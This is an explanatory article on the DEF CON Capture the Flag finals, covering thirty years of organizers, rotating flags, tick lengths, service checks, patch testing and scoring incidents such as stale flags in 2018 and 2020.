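# The DEF CON Capture the Flag finals: rotating flags, service checks and the race between patch and exploit

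## What the finals are and who has run them

DEF CON is a hacker convention held every August in Las Vegas. It draws nearly 30,000 people a year, according to the University of British Columbia (UBC, 2026). UBC students and alumni now help to run the convention's best-known contest, Capture the Flag (CTF), which dates from the fourth DEF CON in 1996. A small number of teams reach the finals each year, most of them through an online qualifier in the spring. The organizers write programs with deliberate security flaws and give every team an identical copy. Each team tries to break into its rivals' copies and steal secret strings of text, while repairing its own copy before the rivals can do the same. Players call this format attack-defense.

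The flawed programs are called services, and the secret strings are called flags. Older rulebooks use the words differently. Legitimate Business Syndicate, which ran the game at the time, used "token" for the stolen string and "flags" for the points on the scoreboard in its *Finals 2013 Rules* (2013).

### One tick, for one team

The game advances in fixed periods called ticks, or rounds. One service in the 2025 final, Jukebooox, was a virtual jukebox that accepted uploaded songs and played them to simulated devices. Teams could attack it by uploading a malicious song, as a player from the team Friendly Maltese Citizens explains in SRLabs' *Competing at the DEF CON CTF Finals 2025* (2025).

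The tick starts when the organizers' system writes a new flag into every team's jukebox. The flag serves only to prove a break-in. *A New Order for a New Era*, Order of the Overflow's rules for 2018, gives a 48-character example made up of digits and capital letters.

Suppose one of twelve teams has found the flaw and built an exploit, in this case a song that gives its sender control of the program. A script sends the song to each of the eleven rivals. Three have already installed a patch, a changed version of the program without the flaw, so the song doesn't work on them. The script reads a flag from each of the other eight and forwards it to the organizers' submission server.

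The rivals are attacking too, so the team's defenders look for their flag being sent out in a packet capture, a recording of the network traffic to and from their own jukebox. If they find it, a rival has stolen the flag, but the defenders now have the song the rival used. They can use it to find the flaw and write a patch. They can also send the same song to the other teams, which players call a replay. Friendly Maltese Citizens did this with the first stage of jukebooox because nobody on the team knew enough about audio modulation to write an exploit quickly.

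The organizers also need to know that each jukebox still plays songs. They usually find out with a service check, a program that connects as an ordinary user would and tries the normal functions. Without it, a team's best defense would be to switch the service off, since an offline service cannot process malicious requests either (Legitimate Business Syndicate, *What is Capture The Flag?*, 2016). Vito Genovese, a member of Legitimate Business Syndicate, told players in a talk that a team loses points when rivals capture its flags and "lots of points" when it fails checks. The talk's slides, *Lessons Learned from Five Years of Building Capture the Flag* (2018), summarize the cycle as depositing a flag, stealing it, redeeming it and checking availability. In 2018 the check came earlier, when teams handed their patches to the organizers, who tested each one and installed only those that passed.

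Under the 2018 rules, the team in this example would then earn eight attack points, one for each stolen flag. It would also earn a defense point for each of its own services that nobody broke into during the tick, as long as any exploits were succeeding. If one rival's song worked on the team's jukebox, the team would get no defense point for that service.

Each tick brings new flags. A team can rerun the same exploit to capture them from every rival that still hasn't patched, and rivals can keep taking the team's flags until it patches its own service. An exploit found at 11 a.m. is therefore worth much more than the same one found at 4 p.m.

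### The qualifier is a different game

Teams earn most places in the finals through a jeopardy-format contest, named after the television quiz. The organizers publish a set of separate puzzles, each with a flag as its answer, and a team gets points for each one it solves. Genovese's slides give an example from another contest in 2017. The player downloads a file, recognizes it as a Windows program, works out that it requires a particular input, guesses the first characters by hand and then writes a short program to guess the rest. The puzzle does not change while the player works on it, and no other team can interfere.

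Organizers also like the format because of that independence. Legitimate Business Syndicate described running a qualifier for more than a thousand teams as real work but "not difficult", with scoring that requires only adding up points and breaking ties by solving time. An attack-defense game takes more engineering because teams interact with each other and with the organizers' systems, and will look for weaknesses in the rules as readily as in the services.

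The 2026 qualifier ran online from May 22 to 24 with open registration, according to the contest-tracking site CTFtime (2026). Teams can be very large, and CloudLabs UFSCar's *DEF CON Quals 2026* (2026) reports roughly 73 participants in one joint Brazilian team. That year's qualifier also included some events in the style of the finals, so the two stages are less distinct than they were.

### Thirty years of organizers

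DEF CON chooses an outside group, usually of former players, to design the services, rules and scoring for several years. The list below follows the one DEF CON published in 2026. The last column gives one feature of each group's games, which the group may not have invented.

| Years | Organizer | A feature of their games |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2001 | Volunteers ("The People") | Teams could bring their own servers |
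| 2002–2004 | Ghetto Hackers | One reference system for all, scored by machine |
| 2005–2008 | Kenshoto | Custom-written services with renewed flags |
| 2009–2012 | DDTek | Twenty teams of eight in 2012 |
| 2013–2017 | Legitimate Business Syndicate | In 2016 and 2017, every team could see every other team's patches |
| 2018–2021 | Order of the Overflow | Organizers ran all the service machines |
| 2022–2025 | Nautilus Institute | A live one-against-one tournament inside the finals |
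| From 2026 | Benevolent Bureau of Birds | Partial points back for stolen flags that the victim recovers from recorded traffic |

The record of the first years is thin, and some of it is disputed. DEF CON's list names no individuals before 2002 and says only that the contest began with one person overseeing it. zeroday's *The first defcons* (2006) reports that the founder of the company nCircle believed he had won the first contest, while Jeff Moss, who founded DEF CON, remembered A.J. Reznor winning the first two, with an attack typed from memory on a machine without a monitor. In the talk *A Brief History of CTF*, a player with ten years of finals experience worries that much of the community's history is still folklore or sits on old blogs that eventually disappear.

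Players' written accounts suggest a loose game. In *Hacker Capture The Flag*, a thread on DEF CON's forum, Temtel recalled that in most years the organizers changed the rules two or three times during play. In *Defcon Capture the Flag*, the fullest account of the 2002 contest, Cowan, Arnold and colleagues write that earlier contests were flawed because teams brought well-prepared servers that did not have to do anything in particular. Few break-ins succeeded as a result, and judges awarded "style points" for creative ones.

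The Ghetto Hackers fixed this in 2002 by giving every team the same reference system, with many security holes, and running a score server that kept testing whether each team's machine still provided the required functions. They kept the list of functions secret. The flag also worked differently from today's. It was a file that identified a team, and an attacker scored by replacing a rival's flag with their own. The point counted only if the attacker's and victim's machines were both working at the time. Cowan and colleagues entered a hardened version of Linux called Immunix and finished second of eight teams, even though they failed the tests for most of the first day and their break-ins earned nothing during that time.

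They praise the new game for its frequent break-ins, but a break-in seldom counted. In their figures, only 13 of 178 scoring rounds registered a flag other than the defender's on a machine. A year later, in *RE: Dreaming of Summer*, a message to a security mailing list, ph00dy (2003) called the contest a system administrators' game and said that a team that had broken into many others came third because its rivals had better uptime.

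Kenshoto moved the game toward its present form. Moss, writing under his hacker name, The Dark Tangent (2005), announced the group in April 2005, along with qualifying rounds and a limit of eight players per team at any one time. In *The DEFCON CTF VM*, a player's archive of old services, Fuzyll (2016) credits Kenshoto with turning the contest toward exploiting and patching compiled programs. In a flyer preserved in *DefCon CTF 2007 Overview* (2007), a page by one of that year's players, Kenshoto promised servers full of "custom services" and points both for reading a secret token and for overwriting one. The player adds that Kenshoto replaced the tokens in every scoring phase, so a team could steal through the same security hole repeatedly. A year earlier, according to *CTF 2006 Overview* (2006), teams had to report their thefts by keying a long string of digits into a telephone.

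The best evidence about DDTek's finals is again what players wrote. Routards (2012), a team that played in several of them, called 20 teams of eight people a "first time ever" for the exercise and thought DDTek had run it smoothly, though the team had expected the opposite. The record is much better from 2013 onward because Legitimate Business Syndicate routinely published its code after each game.

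Choosing organizers from among the players can create conflicts of interest and remove strong teams from the competition. *The Order of the Overflow*, by Shoshitaishvili, Crowell and Doupe, reports that when members of the team Shellphish and their friends bid to run the contest under that name, they had to promise to give Shellphish no information or favors, because the team planned to keep competing. The Benevolent Bureau of Birds, who won the bidding for a fixed four-year term, had won the previous four finals as Maple Mallard Magistrates, so the first game they designed, in 2026, was the first in five years without the strongest team.

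### A recent final

The number of finalists has varied: eight in 2002, twenty in 2012, fifteen in 2016 and 2017, twenty-four in 2018, sixteen in 2020 and 2021, and twelve in 2023 and 2025. Playing time has become shorter. In LinuxSecurity's *hack hack back repeat*, a member of the winning team at one of the Ghetto Hackers' games describes playing for 36 hours without a break. In 2025 the game network was open for 16 hours in total, from 10:00 to 17:00 on the first two days and from 10:00 to 12:00 on the third. According to Georgia Tech, the 2026 schedule was about half an hour longer.

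When the network closes, teams take the services back to their hotels and spend the night looking for flaws and preparing exploits and patches for the morning. Each team has a table on the contest floor with a connection to the game network, but most of its members sit elsewhere. SRLabs describes a hotel suite where most of Friendly Maltese Citizens played, and a VPN from the table for players who were not in Las Vegas. Teams normally have thirty or more players and often combine several clubs. Blue Water, the 2026 winner, drew players from six.

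Two side contests run within the finals. In King of the Hill, teams work on a problem set by the organizers instead of attacking each other. The organizers rank the teams by how well their solutions do and change the problem after some hours. One example from SRLabs is to write the shortest possible machine code that reads a flag, with more bytes forbidden in each round. LiveCTF, which joined the finals in 2022, is a knockout tournament. In each match, one player from each of two teams races to solve the same puzzle, usually in under an hour, while commentators describe the match on a video stream.

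These are the final standings for 2025, according to CTFtime (2025). The team in twelfth place was a contestant, despite its name.

| Place | Team | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maple Mallard Magistrates | 976,068 |
| 2 | Blue Water | 837,676 |
| 3 | SuperDiceCode | 541,693 |
| 4 | Nu1L | 496,550 |
| 5 | RePokemonedCollections | 479,315 |
| 6 | mhackeroni | 478,209 |
| 7 | kalmarunionen | 384,659 |
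| 8 | Friendly Maltese Citizens | 361,790 |
| 9 | KuK Hofhackerei | 347,154 |
| 10 | cold fusion | 306,360 |
| 11 | Shellphish | 287,700 |
| 12 | organizers | 270,525 |

Robert Xiao, who leads UBC's part of the winning team, called the victory "close" in UBC (2025). The final margin was 14 percent of the winner's score. Fifth and sixth place were only 1,106 points apart, or about a quarter of one percent, so it would be unwise to conclude from their order that one team was better.

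In 2026, Blue Water won with 578,103 points, ahead of 0x4b52 with 454,797 and SuperDiceCodeLovers with 425,686. A Blue Water player told Georgia Tech that the team had come second three years in a row. The points are not comparable with those of 2025 because a new group had designed the game.

### Why people who assess AI look at this game

Jeopardy puzzles are fixed tests, and AI models have become very good at those. In *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* (2026), the security firm OtterSec complains that organizers can spend months on a new challenge only for a model released the day before the contest to solve it at the first attempt. The firm has put up $100,000 to support contests that can stay competitive. An attack-defense final is harder because the opponents react. They patch the hole an attacker has been using, watch the traffic, and copy working exploits to use against other teams,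 sometimes including the exploit's author. An AI agent that finds a flaw and then keeps repeating the same attack could do badly here, even though it would do well on a fixed test. Cowan and colleagues were already using the contest to test technology in 2002, when they entered Immunix to see whether years of military-funded research would survive determined attackers. They liked that every team attacks and defends under the same rules, because when one side only attacks and the other only defends, the two end up arguing about which attacks were fair. But a team's score also depends on its opponents, and the 2026 finalists did not have to face the team that had won four years in a row.

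## Setting up the services and rotating the flags

Once the services are finished, the organizers have to decide where they will run and who may log in to those machines. In the 1990s, teams brought their own servers. In 2013, Legitimate Business Syndicate gave each team a machine image with all the services installed and a login called "ctf". This login could act as any of the user accounts that ran the services, so a team could replace a flawed program with its own repaired version. It did not have access to root, the account with full control of the machine, and teams were not allowed to try to get it.

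Each team's image ran on its own physical hardware. According to LegitBS's *Final Writeup* (2013), this removed most of the worry that one team's malicious program would use up everyone else's processor time. The remaining worry was overheating when the lid was off the box.

### Superman defenses

A team with that much access can protect its services without understanding them. LegitBS's *Finals*, an account of how the group built its games, describes teams that wrapped a service in a second program that stopped it from reading the flag file. An attacker could still take control of the service with malicious input, but couldn't make it open that file. Ordinary users never request the flag file, so the service could keep working normally for them.

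Players call this a superman defense. It leaves the flaw in place, and the same wrapper may protect every other service on the machine, including ones the team has never looked at. This would be sensible engineering outside a contest, and the hardened Linux that Cowan and colleagues entered in 2002 was a similar general protection. In the finals, however, it lets a team earn defense points without finding flaws or writing patches, and those skills are most of what the organizers want to test.

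Organizers could design each service so that no such wrapper works, for example by making its normal functions depend on the flag. LegitBS thought this was possible but found it "way easier" to deny teams that kind of access to the machine. In 2016 and 2017, teams uploaded replacement programs to the scoring system, which installed them. LegitBS took this arrangement, called consensus evaluation, from the Cyber Grand Challenge, which the US military research agency DARPA ran as a contest between autonomous computers.

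Order of the Overflow kept the machines when it took over in 2018, and its first rules added limits on which files a team could patch and how many bytes it could change. A small repair fits within such a limit more easily than a general wrapper does. But the limit could be generous. Teams could change up to 628,768 bytes of one file for hyper-o, a 2021 service, according to announcements that Zardus (2021) and other members of the group posted during the game.

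Organizers who run the machines can also choose unusual hardware. Legitimate Business Syndicate could surprise teams with ARM processors, the kind found in phones. For the 2017 final, a member of the group spent about two years designing a new processor with nine bits to the byte instead of eight, according to Fuzyll's *DEFCON 25 CTF Finals*. The services ran in a software emulation of it.

The drawback is that the organizers are now responsible for every breakdown. Order of the Overflow had to bring a small rack of computers to Las Vegas, and in 2018 one service used so much processor time under attack that the infrastructure failed (Order of the Overflow, 2020). The group limited incoming connections the following year. In 2020, when the finals moved online, it could add more machines. The organizers' updates could also undo a team's work. On the Saturday of the 2021 final, an update to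 one family of services removed every team's patches, and teams had to submit them again. On Sunday morning, a change to another service in the same family removed that service's patches.

### Keeping the teams apart

If all the attackers connect to the same copy of a victim's service, they can interfere with each other. An exploit that corrupts memory often crashes the program when it fails, and the next team to connect finds nothing running. Many network programs avoid this by forking, which means starting a separate process for each connection, so a crash ends only that connection. Relying on forking restricts the organizers to programs that can work this way.

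In 2020, Order of the Overflow gave many services a separate copy for every pairing of attacker and victim. With sixteen teams, one service needed 16 × 16 = 256 copies, including one for each team's connection to itself. When team A attacked team B's service, it reached a copy reserved for A's attacks on B. If A crashed that copy, B's service became unavailable to A but stayed up for the other teams, which connected to their own copies.

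Because no two teams shared a copy of a service, the organizers could use new kinds of service, such as a long-running program that did not fork. If teams had shared such a program, any attacker could have crashed it for everyone. Separate copies also made deployment simpler, so each copy of a service called rorschach needed only one process to answer web requests.

Separate copies also let the organizers tolerate more crashes. Hyper-o tended to fail if a team hit it more than once every few seconds, and Zardus told players that this was acceptable because a crash would interrupt only their own attacks. With a shared copy, the same crash would have denied up to fourteen other teams a chance at the flag.

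Private copies don't suit every service. Some of the 2020 designs needed teams to interact inside the same running program, so the organizers left those shared. Each service had a setting, shared or private, and the system that placed the flags depended on it. Private copies are also more work to keep correct, because organizers have to put the right flag and patch into 256 places instead of 16.

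### How long a flag should live

Organizers replace each flag every tick because otherwise the victim would gain nothing by patching after the first theft. The 2013 rules also let each team redeem a given flag only once, so a team could not score repeatedly by resubmitting the same stolen flag.

The once-per-team rule allowed teams to redeem their own flags, which left a smaller share for the rivals who had stolen them. Fourteen of the twenty teams realized this, according to LegitBS. Order of the Overflow's rules later barred teams from redeeming their own flags.

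A flag can remain valid after its replacement arrives. In scoring code that Genovese posted as vito-lbs (2015), a flag lasted for two ticks after the organizers placed it. A team that stole a flag seconds before the change therefore still had time to send it to the submission server.

Ticks have commonly lasted five or six minutes. Fuzyll gives about five minutes for 2017, and Order of the Overflow's *DC 28 CTF Postmortem* gives roughly six for 2020. The 2021 game began with ten-minute ticks and switched to five-minute ticks on the first day. No team had stolen a flag yet, so the switch could affect only the King of the Hill scores, which also accumulated each tick. The organizers changed the length again before the last day. They did not announce the new length, but it was probably shorter, because they cut one service's restart interval from 120 seconds to 60 to suit it.

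The length affects which exploits pay. The table works through some invented cases for one attacker and one unpatched rival over an hour.

| Case | 5-minute ticks | 10-minute ticks |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit is fast and always works | 12 of 12 flags | 6 of 6 flags |
| Exploit takes 7 minutes, one run at a time | 8.6 of 12 | 6 of 6 |
| Exploit works one time in five, with one try a minute | 8.1 of 12 | 5.4 of 6 |
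| Exploit is fast and always works, but the rival patches after 12 minutes | 2 or 3 of 12 | 1 or 2 of 6 |

The seven-minute exploit gets every flag when ticks last ten minutes, because at least one run ends in each tick. With five-minute ticks, it misses more than a quarter of the flags. A team could capture the missed flags by staggering several runs, if the service could handle them. Staggering would not help an exploit that leaks the flag a few characters at a time, because a run that crosses a tick boundary collects part of the old flag and part of the new one.

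If each try of an unreliable exploit works with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in a tick with *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. When *p* is 0.2, the chance is 67 percent for five tries and 89 percent for ten. Longer ticks allow more tries, which narrows the gap between an unreliable exploit and a reliable one, so an organizer who wants to reward reliability should keep ticks short.

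Shorter ticks also make the flags lost a more accurate measure of how late a team patched. The rival in the last row was exposed for 12 minutes, a fifth of the hour. If attacks arrive at the start of each tick, it loses 17 or 25 percent of the hour's flags with five-minute ticks, and 17 or 33 percent with ten-minute ticks, depending on when the exposure begins.

A tick can only be so short because the organizers have to write every flag and run their tests before the next change, and 256 copies in five minutes is nearly one a second for a single service. Restarts can limit an exploit's running time more than the tick does. Once the 2021 service was restarting every 60 seconds, an exploit that needed two minutes of unbroken connection could no longer work, however long the flag lasted.

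Changing the tick length in the middle of a game also changes how many points a team can earn per hour. If every flag is worth one point, an hour of successful attacks at five-minute ticks earns twice as much as an hour at ten-minute ticks. Under the 2013 rules, the organizers could change the scoring period during play. If they shortened it, the team that had the best exploit during the longer ticks would likely complain, because its attacks had earned fewer points per hour.

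### Releasing and retiring services

Organizers release services in stages over the weekend so that teams have new work each day. For each release, they install the program and its service check, then switch both on in the scoring system. A missing check can hold up a finished service. In 2017, Fuzyll almost could not use one service because its check took so long to write, and did not get everything stable until the Saturday of the game.

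Testing beforehand catches fewer problems than one might hope. In *Capture the Flag*, Genovese (2016) compares one tester working for ten hours with twenty teams, who together do ten hours of work in half an hour. The players are therefore likely to find whatever the tester missed within a few hours.

Under the 2018 rules, each service started green on the scoreboard and turned yellow when a team first exploited it. It turned orange after several teams had exploited it heavily, or when the situation had stopped changing, and the organizers then released its network traffic. Red meant that the organizers considered the service exhausted and could retire it at any time. A retired service might stay online for anyone curious, but its flags scored nothing and it never came back into play. Order of the Overflow's *DC CTF 2019 Finals* (2019) repeats the scheme for the following year.

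The colors gave players some warning, but at first they had no set times. In 2020 the organizers set a minimum of two hours each for yellow, orange and red, and promised not to retire any service in the first two hours of a shift. A team that began writing an exploit when a service turned yellow could then normally count on at least six more hours of play. However, a service closed immediately if one team had stolen 600 flags from it.

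Fixed limits are more predictable than the organizers' judgment, but they can end a service before most teams have seen what is in it. Some of the 2020 services had several stages and many flaws, and they were retired at the limit while parts were still unexplored. Order of the Overflow's *DC CTF 2021 Finals* (2021) announced that most services would have limits set in advance and the rest would use the colors. On the first morning, a file sent to the teams accidentally exposed several unreleased services, and the organizers then said the limits would probably not apply. The next day they announced that one service would keep its original limit.

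Preparing releases early risks leaks like this one. The file, an ordinary summary of the state of the game, contained links to programs that nobody was supposed to have yet. The organizers gave the file to everyone, warned that the services might change or never appear, and left teams to decide how much time to spend on them. They handled a later release more safely by letting teams download a 707-megabyte encrypted file in advance and publishing the password on the morning of the last day.

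The file held the full version of hyper-o, which was to replace a simpler one partway through play. Zardus said the switch would come when the leading team had taken between 100 and 400 flags, and sooner if many teams were exploiting the service from the start. Hyper-o was the last in a series of services built around an imaginary cloud-computing company. The organizers had been adding parts to the company since Friday, so that what a team learned about one part helped with the next.

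Jukebooox had three stages in 2025. The first involved audio modulation. The second, released 24 hours after the first, involved misusing memory the program had already freed, and the author described the third as writing machine code in a particular musical key. Stages let organizers get more challenges out of one large program and make it less likely that a single specialist will dominate a service throughout.

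They also favor teams with people to spare. One of Genovese's slides describes a player who has solved service A and started on service B when a new version of A appears, and who must choose which to work on. Friendly Maltese Citizens faced the same choice in 2025. According to SRLabs, the team's players were busy with other services by the time the third stage of Jukebooox came out, and nobody spent much time on it.

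### When the flag is wrong

On the last day of the 2018 final, the captain of the team DEFKOR00T told the organizers that the team had been exploiting a service called reeducation for about 45 minutes and that every flag was full of zeros. The exploit worked, but the organizers' system had not put a real flag where the exploit was reading.

They fixed it, and DEFKOR00T then became the first team to score on the service. Order of the Overflow accepts that the mistake affected the game and writes that it could not award the missing flags retroactively. The fault may have been older than 45 minutes, because a service with no valid flags looks the same as one nobody has managed to exploit until somebody breaks in, which can take a long time. *A BS Analysis Based on Legit Data* (Roptimus, 2014), an outside audit of the scoring database, found that the first theft from a rival in the 2013 game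 came after 6 hours and 17 minutes.

In 2019 the organizers added a program to look for stale flags, flags left in place after the tick had changed. They recall none that year. In 2020 the problem returned in a service called bdooos, with more at stake.

The organizers had designed Bdooos for special hardware but had to move it to ordinary machines two days before the game, when the pandemic closed the office where the hardware was kept. They could not test its patches in the normal way, so they published a team's flag whenever its copy failed a service check. A published flag stayed visible for several ticks after it expired. During the third of the game's four shifts, teams reported stale flags, and the organizers correctly replied that the service was working as designed.

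Before the fourth shift, the developer of bdooos merged the latest version of the group's standard template into the service's files. The merge mistakenly changed the service's setting from shared to private, and the organizers loaded the new setting into the database without noticing. From the start of the shift, their system wrote new flags to the wrong copies, and attackers kept reading old ones.

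Several hours later the team PPP reported stale flags. The organizers assumed it meant the published ones. About an hour after that another team, A\*0\*E, sent a similar report, and the organizers answered with an announcement explaining how published flags worked. They started looking for a bug only when A\*0\*E wrote again eleven minutes later to say that its exploit was running but getting no flags. The stale-flag checker should have found the bug in the first tick. The organizers believed it was running for every service, but it was not.

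A\*0\*E won that final with 970 points to PPP's 968. Order of the Overflow argues that nobody can know how a working bdooos would have changed the result, since every team would have played differently. That seems right, but it also means PPP might have won, since the margin was only two points.

Correct flags can also fail to count. In 2013 a misconfigured network setting slowed some teams' connections to the submission server, so flags they had stolen expired before they could redeem them. The organizers discovered this on Sunday morning, recovered the expired flags from logs and included them in the final scores. They could do this because the teams had held valid strings, whereas in 2018 there were none to recover. Years after the 2013 contest, LegitBS recommended a database that mostly adds records without overwriting old ones and keeps players' actions separate from the points they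 received, so that organizers can correct the scoring and run it again.

In 2021, a smaller fault briefly left some services with a placeholder flag after each restart, before the system wrote the real one. The organizers reduced the confusion by warning teams about it. A team that read the placeholder could tell that its exploit had worked and try again a little later.

### Checks to run every tick

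Order of the Overflow concluded from bdooos that a game needs a well-tested component whose only job is to look for stale flags. That is a good start, but the failures above call for somewhat more:

1. Read the flag back from every copy of every service and compare it with the one in the database. The checker should connect through the addresses that players attack. If it had used the same faulty setting as the program that wrote the flags in 2020, it could have found the right flags in the wrong copies and reported no problem.

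2. Run a working exploit against an unpatched copy that belongs to the organizers. This catches a flag that is present but that an attacker cannot reach. Legitimate Business Syndicate kept a private copy of its services for a similar purpose, to make sure that its service checks worked. That probably explains something that puzzled Roptimus, who found the organizers checking a copy of their own for the first 99 rounds of 2013 and failing 16 times.

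3. Redeem a test flag from a connection with the same speed limits as a team's table. A test from the organizers' side of the network could have missed the 2013 fault entirely.

4. Count the results. With 16 teams and one private service there should be 256 readings, and a missing reading should raise the same alarm as a wrong one. Even the ordinary service checks ran in only 260 of the 263 rounds in 2013.

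5. Watch the rejected submissions. One team sending an expired flag may have a slow script. If two strong teams send expired flags from the same service within a few ticks, someone should look at the service before replying to either of them.

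## Checking patches and keeping services available

Service checks stop teams from defending themselves by switching everything off, but a team can still disable part of a service. For example, a jukebox service could keep running but refuse every uploaded song, or refuse only songs as long as the malicious one. Either change would stop the attack, and a check that only connected and read the menu would not detect it.

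The check therefore has to use the features that contain the flaws. LegitBS built its finals services with features to test and, ideally, several unrelated flaws. But a thorough check also fails some legitimate patches, such as one that changes the wording of an error message.

Attackers can't reliably check whether services are working on the organizers' behalf, because when an exploit gets no answer, the owner may have patched the service or broken it, or the machine may be overloaded. The Overseers Collective's *DEF CON Capture the Flag Organizers Proposal* (2025), a bid to run the finals that lost to the Birds, lists this among the faults of the existing game. Heavy attacks can overwhelm the organizers' machines, and teams can't tell the resulting failures from a real defense.

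### Charging for failed checks

In 2013 the system run by the organizers, Legitimate Business Syndicate, checked every team's copy of every service once per scoring period. A team whose copy failed the check lost 19 points, which went to the teams whose copies still worked. A team also lost 19 points if rivals stole one of its flags, no matter how many rivals did so.

This let teams repair their programs as they liked, without needing the organizers' approval. The checks continued as long as a service was in play, so they could catch a patch that worked at first but crashed an hour later.

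Because the penalties for a stolen flag and a failed check were equal, a team that lost its flag every tick and couldn't write a patch would lose nothing more by switching the service off, and it could fall behind the thief more slowly. With twenty teams, a lone thief took all 19 points the victim lost, gaining 38 points on it each tick. If the victim shut the service down, the other nineteen teams got one point each, so the thief gained only 20. A service could also run out of points to lose, after which a failed check carried no penalty.

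Organizers can avoid this by penalizing a failed check more heavily than a theft. The Overseers Collective proposed giving a team one defense point per round for each rival that failed to break into its service, and none if the service failed its check. With twelve teams, a team could then lose 11 points for a failed check, but only one for each rival that broke in. Switching the service off would make sense only if nearly all of the team's rivals were already breaking into it.

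A higher penalty also means that teams lose more points for the organizers' mistakes and for other failed checks that are not their fault. A rival's clumsy exploit can crash a service just before a check, or the network can drop the connection. Even the organizers' own copy, which presumably nobody was patching, failed 16 checks in 2013. LegitBS told teams when it found such a fault and recalculated the scores later.

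Teams can also try to recognize the check. If the organizers' program always connects from the same address, or sends the same requests in the same order, a team can find the pattern in its packet captures. It can then write a patch that answers those requests correctly and refuses all others, so the service passes every check even though it doesn't work for anyone else. Organizers can make this harder by varying the requests and sending them from the same addresses as attacks. In 2016 the organizers ran the teams' exploits themselves and mixed them with the ordinary checks, so teams could not distinguish the two by source address.

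### Consensus evaluation

In that 2016 game, a service also failed all its checks, by design, in the round after its team uploaded a patch. Any attack on it during that round failed too. The new program started passing checks in the next round. LegitBS's *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* (2016) summarizes the rule as "Patching has a cost." A team that replaced its program every round would never have a working service, so teams had to decide which repairs were worth a failed round.

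The patch also became available to every other team as soon as the organizers fielded it. LegitBS argued that defenders outside the contest can't keep their repairs secret either, since people routinely analyze software updates to find out what they fix. In the finals, a rival could compare the patched program with the original, find the flaw from the instructions that had changed, and attack every team that hadn't patched it.

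Rivals could also install the patch themselves, as LegitBS told them before the game. The 2016 scoring took account of a program's speed and memory use, so a team that copied an efficient patch got that benefit too. The main weakness of public patches as a test of skill is that a weak team can copy a strong team's defense without understanding the flaw, so its defense score is a poor measure of its own ability.

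However, attackers can examine the exact program they are attacking and look for flaws the patch missed. One player told LegitBS after the 2017 game that this made it feel more like a battle with another person. The scoring that year let a team keep everything it stole if no other team had robbed the same service, which rewarded teams for finding a hole in a patch that everyone else had copied. LegitBS thought the combination worked very well.

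To avoid helping rivals, teams can obfuscate a patch, which means rewriting it to make it hard for people to follow. This helps hide the flaw, but rivals can still install the patched program without understanding it. Obfuscated code also tends to be bigger and slower, which would have lowered a team's score in 2016.

A team can respond more aggressively by planting a backdoor in its patch. It repairs the original flaw but adds a few instructions that send out the flag when the service receives a secret input. The service checks never send that input, so the patch passes them. Another team that copies the patch is then protected from every attacker except the team that wrote it, which no longer has to share the stolen points. In their bid to run the game, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues described backdooring patches, stealing them and writing exploits aimed at them as parts of a "meta-game"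 that open patches had added.

To copy another team's patch safely, a team has to account for every instruction that differs from the original, or use the patch only to locate the flaw and then write its own fix. Either approach takes time, during which the service remains open to attack. Obfuscation slows the comparison, which makes a backdoored patch more dangerous.

By 2025, when the Nautilus Institute ran the contest, patches were public again. In an account published by SRLabs, a Friendly Maltese Citizens player writes that every team could see and copy every patch, and that some teams planted backdoors in their own. Other teams had special tools for altering their patches. Friendly Maltese Citizens had none and wanted to build some.

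It is less clear how Nautilus made sure that patched services worked. The SRLabs account mentions points for keeping services running, but only when describing attack-defense contests in general. The Nautilus Institute published the source code of its 2022 services but not the systems that hosted them, so the code doesn't show whether Nautilus tested patches before installing them or penalized failed checks afterward. Nautilus used public patches in 2025, but that doesn't prove it did so from 2022 to 2024. The Birds' method in 2026 is also unclear. When DEF CON announced the group as organizers, it didn't describe any rules for patches.

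### Testing before deployment

The members of Order of the Overflow had found failed checks frustrating as players. When they took over in 2018, they abolished the penalty and relied on testing patches before installing them. If a patch failed, the old version kept running. If an installed patch later failed the tests, the organizers would remove it. The rules from 2018 to 2021 had no uptime score.

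According to Order of the Overflow (2020), the advantage is that players don't have to worry about losing points to "opaque testing failures". A team with a good patch may still not know why the test rejected it. Order of the Overflow (2021) added a promise to try to help when a patch failed for a reason unrelated to the service.

However, teams can also use penalty-free tests to find out which features the organizers check. A team could submit a patch that removes a whole feature. If the patch passes, the tests do not cover that feature, and the team can leave it out along with any flaws it contained. Under the 2013 rules, each such attempt would have risked 19 points.

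A team can also write a patch designed to detect the test, as it can with repeated checks. The patched service could behave normally for its first few minutes and then stop answering. This would be especially useful without an uptime score, because a dead service would still earn defense points whenever rivals lost flags on theirs. In 2018 the organizers threatened to take away the patching rights of teams that abused the system. By 2020 they were reviewing patches by hand after installing them. The scoring did nothing to discourage downtime, so the penalty had to be severe. A team could be disqualified, even retroactively, for a patch built to pass the tests and then bring its service down.

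### Limits on what a patch may change

The byte limits that Order of the Overflow imposed against general wrappers also leave less room for code that recognizes a test. A genuine repair can be tiny, like the one *DEF CON 26 CTF Writeups* (Hume, 2018) describes for reeducation, the service whose flags had been full of zeros. Reeducation ran small programs that visitors submitted, and it had to stop them from reading memory beyond their own code. It measured the code as 1,024 bytes but then treated that number as a count of eight-byte words. A submitted program could read eight times as much memory as it should, including the flag, which was stored directly after the code.

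The service already divided the length by eight elsewhere for another purpose. Hume swapped the order of two instructions so that the division came first and everything used the correct length. A teammate submitted the seven-byte patch 15 minutes before the contest ended, and it passed. The scoreboard was hidden on the last day, so Hume never found out whether the patch had earned any points.

Teams can also infer from a patch limit what fix the organizers expect. Another 2018 service, bew, was a web page that printed whatever text visitors submitted. It tried to reject program code by running each submission and checking whether it caused an error, so malicious code ran before it could be rejected. Teams could change a large number of bytes, but only in the file that held this filter. Hume's team, Samurai, concluded that the organizers wanted them to write a proper filter in that file. Organizers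 who want teams to find the flaw unaided would need to allow changes in other files too, or set the same limit for every service.

Samurai thought writing the filter would be a lot of work and looked for a way around it. Code submitted through the flaw could alter the running server, and the change lasted until the server restarted. The team prepared a submission that closed the flaw to everyone who didn't include a secret phrase. It planned to use this on its own server, and on its rivals' servers so that only Samurai could keep stealing their flags.

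On its own server, this would have been a patch that bypassed the organizers' tests. It was crude, rejecting any text that contained a slash or an underscore. When play resumed on the last morning, Samurai found that another team had already closed the flaw on Samurai's server, probably after leaving itself a way in. The organizers began restarting the servers every couple of minutes, which wiped out such changes and gave everyone another chance to get in.

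Tests before deployment cover only the file a team submits, so organizers who use them still need to watch the running program or restart it often. Repeated checks would have detected a broken page, but they would also have penalized the owner for damage a rival had done.

### Two incidents in 2020

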